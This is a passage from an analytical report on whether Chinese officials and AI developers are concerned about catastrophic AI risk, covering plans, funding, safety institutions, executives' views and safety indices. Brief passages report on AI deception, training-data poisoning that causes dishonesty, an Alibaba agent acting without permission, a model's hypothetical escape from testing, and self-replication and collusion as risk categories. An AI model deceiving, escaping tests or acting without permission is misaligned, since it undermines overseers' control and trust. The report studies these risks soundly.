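Experts close to the regulator have gone further. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts wrote the proposal, and AI Safety in China reports that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed letting the State Council suspend the development of specific high-risk AI under strict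 conditions. These two proposals come closest to accepting slower development, though only in an emergency.

### How Chinese and American documents compare

The most systematic comparison with the United States was finished before any version of the Framework existed. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in April 2024. They left out international declarations to see what each side said at home. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risks and remedies discussed. Two of them then independently rated the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

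They found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on lack of transparency for users, and moderate on dangerous capabilities. The countries agreed less about remedies than about risks.

The moderate rating for dangerous capabilities hides large differences. Both sides mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but CAICT grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content. Siddiqui and colleagues found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades human control, and judged the subject "much more widely discussed" in the United States. Someone who quoted only the summary could claim that China and America broadly agree about dangerous AI, even though the agreement was weakest on loss of control.

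The study also mostly compares the Biden administration with a mixture of Chinese companies and officials. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while nearly half of the 241 Chinese passages came from companies. President Trump has since revoked the order, and Siddiqui and colleagues observe that his administration avoids the word "safety". Since they collected their documents, TC260 has written three passages on loss of control, expressing more alarm each time. Anyone who repeated the study with documents from late 2026 would probably find a much smaller gap between the two governments on this subject, and perhaps none.

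## What plans, money and institutions show about priorities

Plans and budgets are better evidence than speeches of how a government ranks its aims, because it can't spend the same money on both growth and safety, and because officials work hardest on the numerical targets their superiors check. China's AI plans set targets for adoption, and its funds put large sums into chips and computing, while official promises on safety rarely include a number. Part of that gap reflects priorities, but part of it arises because data centres cost far more than safety research and because headline totals overstate what the state spends.

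### What AI Plus promises

The main text of AI Plus is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released that August. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets, which are narrower than most accounts suggest, are for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The listed devices are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home products and wearables. The document gives no denominator for the rate, so 70% could be a share of sales, households or companies.

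Lin (2025), in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* article *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, restated this as 70% adoption of AI applications in all six fields. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin described the aim as getting AI into 70% of industry within four or five years. Both versions make the programme sound more drastic than it is, because China could get a long way towards the real target just by replacing old phones and cars with new ones. A follow-up policy for factories, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, sets a more modest goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark companies.

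The State Council's text has one paragraph on safety, near the end. It lists black-box models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias as risks but does not mention loss of control. The text calls for better tests of what models can do, with the stated aim of improving the models.

The State Council also wanted companies to develop AI companions faster, eight months before regulators banned virtual partners for minors. The planning commission coordinates the AI Plus programme, which is better evidence of what that side of the government wants than of what the regulators want.

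### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The government published the outline of its plan for 2026 to 2030 on 13 March 2026, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the outline, compared with six in the previous plan. Chorzempa also noted its strong resemblance to the Trump administration's AI plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and spread.

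In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to build national computing hubs, study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" ones, and encourage work on agents and robots while "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The governance chapter includes a risk management system for the "full lifecycle" of AI, which could include training. The harms named in that chapter are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The national security chapter puts political security "at the top of the agenda", which fits the control-first reading, although the sentence is about security in general, not AI.

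The planners used firmer language about biotechnology, promising to "strictly regulate" its research and development. They made no such promise about AI research. Angela Zhang, a law professor who contributed to the same forum, pointed out that the plan prescribes "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries, in which regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. This works for harms that a government can see and repair, but it works for a catastrophe only if regulators accept a near miss, such as a model's escape from a test, as the trigger.

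Triolo told the forum that five-year plans now offer high-level guidance, and that Beijing stays flexible about how to carry it out. A single phrase in a plan about "general AI" or "full lifecycle" risk management is therefore a weak commitment until a ministry backs it with funding or a rule.

The plan's defence chapters contain no sign of restraint. The government promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to bring frontier technology from civilian companies into the armed forces. Giving up a weapon that rivals are building would be strong evidence of concern, and China has not done so. But most worried governments would not do so either while their rivals were arming, and a drone that picks its own targets poses a different danger from a system that improves itself. The military's enthusiasm is good evidence that talk of "human control" has not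 led China to hold AI back in every use that might kill people, but weaker evidence about whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of frontier models.

### Money for chips and computing

State money has flowed into chips for much longer than into AI models. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes three rounds of a national chip fund since 2014 and a smaller AI fund that the government set up in January 2025. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) reported that the AI fund draws on the chip fund's third round, so adding the two together counts some money twice. A third fund makes venture investments. Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) reported that the central government provided a tenth of this fund's target and that the fund will back biotechnology as well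 as chips.

The biggest state scheme may not happen in its reported form. Agencies were still drafting it in June, according to The Business Times' *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (2026), which describes a network of linked computing hubs. Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026) adds that the plan would run for five years and use 80% domestic technology.

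Companies spend more each year than any of these schemes does. The consultancy Rhodium Group surveyed 13 listed Chinese companies and expected their spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

| Programme | Size in yuan | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, three rounds, 2014–2024 | 687 billion | Mainly the state's |
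| AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion | The state's, partly from the chip fund |
| Venture fund, 2025 | 100 billion, with a goal of 1 trillion | Central government first, then local governments and private investors |
| Computing network, draft, 2026 | 2 trillion over five years | Not settled |
| AI infrastructure of 13 companies, 2026 | 932 billion in one year | The companies' |

The draft computing plan would average 400 billion yuan a year over five years, less than half of what the 13 companies expected to spend in 2026. Rhodium still put China's build-out at only 15% to 20% of America's.

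These sums are strong evidence that the state and the companies think AI will be valuable, but weaker evidence of any particular vision for it. Wang explains that local officials change posts every three to five years and need results to show before they move. When Beijing names a priority, they rush to fund it. Between 2023 and 2024 they and others proposed more than 500 data centre projects, and many of the centres built since the boom began have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. The empty ones may be evidence of little more than how officials get promoted. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that by November 2026 an official Party publication was warning about data centres without enough demand.

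The same incentives discourage safety research. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A laboratory that studies whether models deceive their testers produces few jobs and little tax, and its greatest success, preventing a disaster, would be hard to see. Local governments would probably neglect such work even if Xi were very worried about AI safety.

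### What goes to safety

Neither AI Plus nor the five-year plan's chapters on AI specify a sum for safety research, so there is no official figure to compare with the 932 billion yuan. Companies pay for the tests that filing requires, but mostly to control what their chatbots write. Much of the work on catastrophic risk is funded from larger budgets, so outsiders cannot see its cost. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs a safety research programme called AI45 and maintains OpenCompass, a system that tests hundreds of abilities in Chinese and foreign models. A Beijing group led by the scientist Zeng Yi has built ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that extends to catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo, Graylin and colleagues see a division of labour in which researchers in Shanghai build the testing systems and those in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

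Even an exact total for spending on catastrophic risk would be hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China employed 1,000 full-time researchers on catastrophic risk, and that each cost a million yuan a year in pay and another million in computing. That would be a serious effort, but it would cost 2 billion yuan a year, about 0.2% of what the 13 companies planned to spend on infrastructure. It would be more informative to know whether the amount was growing, and whether the ratio of risk research to infrastructure spending was lower in China than in the United States.

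CnAISDA's budget would be the most useful one to see. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how the institution was founded. Chinese scientists who worried about advanced AI gained standing at home when foreigners invited them to the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and when some of them signed an international statement on the risk of extinction. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, a well-connected group began organizing a Chinese counterpart, which it launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

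CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Tsinghua University is at its centre and supplies its address and telephone number. Other members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. CCID, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry, is also a member but has little background in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent development interests. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", reverses the order.

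The British and American institutes began as new government organisations that test models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, do their own research and work with foreign counterparts. CnAISDA mainly works with foreign counterparts, and it also advises the Chinese government. Some of its members test models, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association itself would take on such work in China. Consistent with this, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. Its leaders credibly claim to have the government's support, though the exact relationship is unclear.

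CnAISDA's founders spent years building it, which is good evidence that they are worried. Its existence is poor evidence that the government is worried, because the government endorsed it but apparently gave it little other support. Singer and colleagues think the government endorsed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

Triolo is more hopeful, arguing that the lack of a single powerful institute need not mean neglect, because Beijing also manages semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology through overlapping institutions. That is a fair answer to people who look for a copy of the British institute. But in semiconductors, those institutions were accompanied by 687 billion yuan in funding. Triolo also found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand to see another company's model before release, or that its results affect a regulator's decisions. The laboratory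 builds models too, so it would be examining its competitors' work.

The contrast with the West is easy to overstate. When CnAISDA began, the new American administration was stressing AI's opportunities over its dangers, and it soon dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

### Racing to AGI or spreading AI

In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin says that China wants good-enough AI in as much of its economy as possible, and that only one or two of its laboratories share Silicon Valley's belief that AGI will decide everything. Graylin rejects the assumption, held by many Americans, that China is racing them to AGI.

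The official texts mostly support Graylin. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, found that the five-year plan mentions AGI only as something to explore, and that the government's 2026 work report leaves it out. A government that expected AGI within two years and meant to get there first would probably give it more attention.

Some influential scholars go further. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a professor at Renmin University who often talks to planning commission officials, contrasts an American quest for a god-like machine with a Chinese approach that resembles a craftsman improving with practice. Di suspects that the American "singularity" may never arrive. Yang Jianlei (2026), a computer scientist at Beihang University, calls AI a tool without consciousness and warns against "large-model worship" in the essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do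 we need more?"), published in a Party theory journal. Neither scholar speaks for the leadership, but both published in outlets that officials read.

However, there is also evidence of Chinese interest in building AGI. Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, whose founder openly wants to build AGI, and that investors expect long-term government support for the company. Other Chinese laboratories count AGI among their goals, though they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work". The five-year plan includes feasibility studies for enormous computing clusters, which are most useful for training very large models. Graylin's comparison of budgets is also too simple. It puts annual spending at $50 billion to $80 billion in China and more than $1 trillion in the United States, but Rhodium's figure for just 13 Chinese companies is $139 billion.

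A shortage of chips could explain the focus on adoption even if Chinese and Western beliefs about AI were the same. A country that cannot train the largest models has good reason to say that they do not matter. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argued in the DigiChina forum that American export controls had pushed the planners towards getting more work from the chips they have, for instance by sending computing jobs to underused data centres. Graylin and colleagues heard from practitioners that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Yang comes close to admitting the connection, describing training chips as a bottleneck and then presenting the blockade as a chance for China to stop copying the West's "brute-force" approach.

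Chips cannot be the whole explanation, though, because money is scarce too. In November 2026, *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to be a more decisive limit than chips in the long run. Beijing cannot order Nvidia to sell it chips, but it could give DeepSeek much more money, and DeepSeek could spend some of it on renting foreign chips abroad, as other Chinese developers do. If China's leaders believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, they would be unlikely to let their most famous laboratory run short of money. DeepSeek's shortage is the best single piece of evidence that they are not racing in the American sense, although a large state investment in the company next year would weaken that evidence.

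Who gets new chips will be another test of priorities, because a chip serving a government office cannot train a frontier model at the same time. Huawei planned to release the full version of its Atlas 950, which links up to 8,192 chips, at the end of 2026. Triolo expected the first users to be Huawei, state-backed cloud companies, telecoms operators and state-owned firms, ahead of independent frontier laboratories. If these users still come first once chips are plentiful, it will be hard to explain the emphasis on adoption by scarcity. The test is imperfect because laboratories with reliable access to Nvidia's chips would rather keep using them.

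### Unworried or unconvinced

If Graylin is right that China is mainly spreading the AI that already exists, it doesn't follow that its leaders are relaxed about the dangers, or that they have wisely chosen the safer path. A leader who does not expect AGI soon has little reason to fear it, but might be terrified if they came to expect it. Another leader might expect AGI in two years and not be worried. Both would fund AI Plus and spend little on safety, but only the first would be likely to change course after a convincing demonstration of the danger.

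Evidence that China was racing to build advanced AI also would not show whether its developers and policymakers are worried about it, because fear that a rival will build it first can make worried people hurry. Dario Amodei wants to slow the race, yet he runs Anthropic, one of the leading companies in it.

AI Plus promotes the spread of AI but does not limit how capable a model may become. If agents reached 90% penetration, a fault that made them exceed their instructions would do far more damage than it could today, so even a government that cared only about adoption would have a practical reason to want them under control.

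AI Plus and the five-year plan both came before the OpenAI incident and TC260's warning about self-improving AI, so they are evidence of what the leadership thought before those events. The next annual work report, due in March 2027, will be the first since then. A budget line for safety research in that report would be stronger evidence that safety is a priority than another sentence about human control.

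## What developers say and do

The leaders of China's AI companies talk about AGI more openly than officials do. Some also talk about superintelligence or AI that improves itself, but they seldom discuss in public what could go wrong. Their companies publish much less about dangerous capabilities than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about as little as the French company Mistral. The reason is hard to tell from outside, since a company may publish little because it isn't worried or because it tests in private.

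### Executives on AGI and danger

In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave a talk on the company's path to AGI. He treated AGI as a certain first step, after which AI would become superintelligent, partly by repeatedly improving itself. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice of an NBC News report, presents Alibaba's new language as a challenge to the common belief that China cares only about practical applications. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, and customers who expect superintelligence will expect to need a lot of it. The talk is therefore better evidence of the future Alibaba wants to be associated with than of what Wu privately expects.

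Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public, so a leaked May 2026 talk to investors is unusually useful. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about for 3 hours and 44 minutes behind closed doors?"; 李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the record of the talk. The business site Huxiu published a transcript but warned that speech-recognition software had produced it and that names and numbers might be wrong.

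Liang described progress in AI as a staircase. The step in 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons through a problem before answering, and the step in 2026 was agents. The next step is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning indefinitely. Liang thinks such a model could do almost everything people can do, including the research needed to build its own successor, and he calls this point a "singularity". AI would move into robots only after that, and the robots could do housework and look after the elderly.

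This is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei fears most, and Liang presented it as a milestone. Huxiu's summary of the talk has five headings, from the company's vision to its staffing, and none is about danger. Investors had come to hear about DeepSeek's prospects, so the omission is only weak evidence that Liang is unworried. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Anthropic warned investors about "existential" dangers when it prepared to sell shares. But companies are expected to list risks in a prospectus, and nobody expected Liang to list them in his talk.

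Liang called restraint (*kezhi*) DeepSeek's core strategy, by which he meant passing up quick profits, not caution about AI. He said that a company that tried to keep the benefits of AI for itself would be abandoned by history, and that restraint made DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, also understood restraint as patience in pursuit of AGI.

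Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), has gone furthest in public. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the letter, counted 15 signatures from current staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from their leaders. It also notes that Zhang and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

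Zhipu risked little when Zhang signed, because no government was about to impose a ban and a ban would have hurt the leading American developers first. But Zhang was under no pressure to sign, and the Chinese government has not called for a ban. He probably thinks superintelligence is possible, since he asked for it to be prohibited.

Jacques Thibodeau, an AI safety researcher, argued in November 2026 that Chinese firms believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu's talk and Zhang's signature both count against this claim. Liang expects AI to build better AI, but when he described the consequences to investors, he talked about helpful robots, not a machine that far surpasses humans. Thibodeau may therefore be right about what many Chinese developers expect, even though some of the most prominent ones talk about superintelligence.

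ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to require contact with the physical world, whereas people in Silicon Valley expect software to improve itself very quickly. The Chinese view gives less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, because building robots and running experiments take time. Liang, who heads China's most famous laboratory, is an exception because he puts self-improvement before robots.

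There is much less evidence about Moonshot and Tencent. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a panel that included Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had joined Tencent, discussed whether the company that builds a model should also build the products on top of it. A business discussion like this is weak evidence of whether the participants fear catastrophe.

By autumn 2026 the subject had become harder to avoid. Thorbecke reports that a DeepSeek paper with Liang among its authors warned that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. Xu evidently thought the American worries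 were real but did not yet apply to China, which is a reason to expect Chinese executives' views to change as their models improve.

Chinese executives are also less free to talk. According to a Reuters report cited by the Future of Life Institute, Beijing told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. When Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, spoke at a state-backed conference in 2025, he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but his main example was job loss, which is a different concern from loss of control and safer to discuss.

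### The same checklist for every firm

The Future of Life Institute examined nine companies, three of them Chinese, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It did not examine Moonshot or Tencent. The last column gives each company's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 | Published a risk framework | Published tests of its flagship for biological, chemical or cyber dangers | Score |
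|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, but limited | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | 0.33 |

Companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Two years later, neither Zhipu nor Mistral had done so. Major Chinese developers also signed the domestic pledge of December 2024, organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, which works with CAICT. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing such commitments, but one reviewer dismissed them as "generic and used only as a reference". Signing takes little effort,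 but it lets outsiders check whether a company did what it promised.

The gap is widest in tests for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and it published their findings. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber risk tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. When DeepSeek released its earlier V3.2 model, Transformer complained in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing beforehand.

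Zhipu's technical report on its GLM-5 model gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real software. Zhipu presented the score as evidence of skill. Anthropic used the same test in its assessment of cyber risk. The two companies may have measured the same thing, but only Anthropic went on to consider what the result meant for safety.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. It has a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who mostly work on immediate problems such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions. Zhipu says it has run an emergency drill, can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and has a 24-hour line to government agencies. It also has an internal plan for keeping AGI under control, which it says it has not published because the field is moving fast and much about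 the solutions is uncertain.

One of Zhipu's answers is especially relevant to loss of control. The survey asked whether companies deliberately train a copy of a model to be good at dangerous tasks, to see how dangerous it could become. Zhipu said it had done this for deception and autonomy, but not for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI had not done it for GPT-5.5, because it said outsiders cannot retrain a model whose weights it keeps private, but had done it for an earlier open-weight model. If Zhipu's answer is accurate, the company worked on one of Amodei's main concerns and told almost nobody.

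Alibaba has safety staff both in the team that builds its Qwen models and in its wider security department. DeepSeek has a head of AI governance but has not said how many people work on safety. These teams are hard to compare with American ones because Anthropic and OpenAI listed teams when asked for staff numbers.

All of this describes the position in June. In September and October, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. A staged release costs a company money because some customers have to wait, but a company might also release a model in stages because it is short of chips.

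### A framework with yellow and red lines

No Chinese company in the index has published a framework, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds models, wrote one with Concordia AI. The framework covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

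For each danger the laboratory sets two thresholds. A red line marks a level of risk that it considers intolerable, and a yellow line below it is an early warning. The lines divide models into three zones:

- Green: developers can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: they need stronger safeguards and should control who can use the model.
- Red: they should suspend development, deployment or both.

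The laboratory bases this on its "AI-45° law", under which capability and safety should advance roughly together, along the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. It tested a range of recent frontier models and put all of them in the green and yellow zones. Later work covered agents that expand their own memory and tools, and the effect of bad training data on a model's honesty. Contaminating between 1% and 5% of the data was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas.

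The red zone is the clearest statement by a Chinese developer that some results should stop development, a position that is the highest of the four levels of concern. A company with customers would lose money by keeping such a commitment, but Shanghai AI Laboratory depends much less on sales. No model has crossed a red line, so nobody knows whether the laboratory would stop.

American companies used to offer a stronger version of the same promise. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anyone who faults Chinese companies for having no such pledge should compare them with the current American pledges rather than the 2024 versions.

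### How the scores are made

The Future of Life Institute bases its score on grades from seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who leads a safety institute in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know about, weighing the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages the grades.

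An overall score is a poor guide to concern about catastrophe, because it mixes very different things. Companies gain credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy, for reporting to a G7 scheme and for signing the European Union's code of practice, none of which a company in Hangzhou has much reason to do. They can also gain credit for endorsing the institute's own letter on superintelligence. The separate grades are more informative:

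| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |

On current harms, which include performance on safety benchmarks and real incidents, Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. On existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very capable AI, all three Chinese companies failed, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The divide was between three companies and all the others, rather than between Chinese and Western companies.

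Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models rather than developers' documents. Its risk index combines how capable a model is at dangerous tasks with how well its safeguards hold up, so a more capable model needs better safeguards to keep the same score. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports an early round of results, in which the highest index recorded so far rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, even though these models were among the most capable. The indices for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose and then fell.

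Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. It reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Two months earlier, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. If a company's index falls after a bad result, that is mild evidence that somebody there was paying attention. But a company may strengthen its safeguards because customers or regulators complained about something else, and readers cannot tell from the index which motive it had.

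CAICT's evaluations have closer ties to the government. Its July 2025 tests covered nine coding models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of the 15 high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one a "controllable" risk. AI Safety in China reports that in these tests, people without expertise who asked for attack software got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of more advanced attempts to trick them.

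CAICT did not test American models, so these figures cannot show whether Chinese models are worse. ChinAI notes that CAICT also kept most of the results anonymous. Companies volunteer for the tests, and in 2026 CAICT invited them to register for a new round that would end with certificates and published results. A company that takes part learns about its models' faults with little risk of embarrassment. Participation is therefore weak evidence of concern, but it does mean that Chinese companies' own publications leave out some of the testing their models go through.

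### Why Chinese companies publish so little

Lack of concern is the obvious explanation, and it fits the cheerful way Liang described the singularity. It fits Zhipu less well, given Zhang's signature and the company's tests for deception. Alibaba is also a partial exception, because it has publicised problems that a company gains little from publicising. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised it for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave and for dealing properly with an incident in which an agent had acted without permission.

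The American companies also show that a poor record on disclosure is weak evidence that a founder is not afraid of AI. Elon Musk told a court in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", yet his company xAI scored lower than Zhipu and Alibaba, and reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

A shortage of money and chips explains part of the gap. In Huxiu's transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American companies had. One reason to believe him is that such an admission can be used against his own company, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* shows. In Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, visitors to China report hearing the same complaint from practically every AI researcher they met. Hiring biology experts and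 running long tests of agents is expensive, and a company with few chips will be tempted to use them for training instead.

But Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, published no more about these dangers than DeepSeek did, and xAI is not poor either. A lack of resources also better explains why a company runs few tests than why it doesn't publish the results, since publishing them takes almost no extra resources.

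A Chinese company also has reason to fear its regulator. Filing, its main compliance burden, does not require it to report whether a model could help make a weapon, so a company that announced such a danger would invite trouble it could have avoided. If this fear affects what companies disclose, they should be franker with officials than with the public, and Zhipu's answers fit that prediction. Zhipu said it had a written policy of notifying the authorities, but not the public, if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had no written policy of notifying anyone outside the company. Alibaba's disclosure suggests that the fear does not always keep companies quiet, since Alibaba published an embarrassing fact about its own models.

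DeepSeek reportedly runs tests that it does not publish, and Zhipu has described tests whose results outsiders have not seen. Neither account comes with data that an outsider could check, and the Future of Life Institute says it had to take companies' answers on trust.

American companies are used to making their own promises, while Chinese companies tend to wait for a government standard and follow it. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this explains some of the difference in voluntary commitments, although one of its reviewers called complete deference to the government a strategy of "complete passivity" for highly advanced AI. Some American disclosure is no longer voluntary, either. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the institute found that companies were producing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines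 approached. What Anthropic and OpenAI publish is therefore also becoming weaker evidence of concern.

Private testing probably explains some of DeepSeek's and Zhipu's silence, and nobody in China has required any of the three companies to say more. Their low disclosure is therefore only weak evidence that they lack concern. It matters more for safety, because outsiders cannot correct mistakes in tests they never see.

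### What open weights reveal

Most of the leading Chinese developers give away the weights of strong models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot take it back after discovering a danger, so these releases may at first look like proof that the developers are not worried.

However, the developers have other reasons to release their models openly. Liang told investors that openness was DeepSeek's original intention and cost it nothing. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover its hardware costs in ten months, and Liang argued that other companies could not host the same model as cheaply. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's most advanced models are likely to stay open. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds several commercial strategies among Chinese developers of open-weight models, and doubts about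 whether these will be profitable in the long run.

A shortage of chips makes giving models away more attractive, because a company that can't serve many users itself can become widely used only if others supply the chips. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it lacked the computing power to serve more. According to Scientific American, Moonshot still planned to release the full weights by 27 July, which would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. British and American government testers judged K3 to be about six months behind the American frontier.

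The government has its own reasons to support open weights. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe this support as a deliberate response to the lack of computing power, and say it also gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models*, Graham Webster also cites prestige and influence abroad. He concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Officials could still be seriously worried about later models.

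Because developers have so many other motives for releasing weights, a release is weak evidence of their attitudes to risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unworried Chinese developer would release its best model's weights 95% of the time, and that a developer that ranked catastrophic risk high would still do so 70% of the time, because it thought current models were not yet dangerous enough to withhold. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance that the developer ranked the risk high should lower that estimate to 24% after a release.

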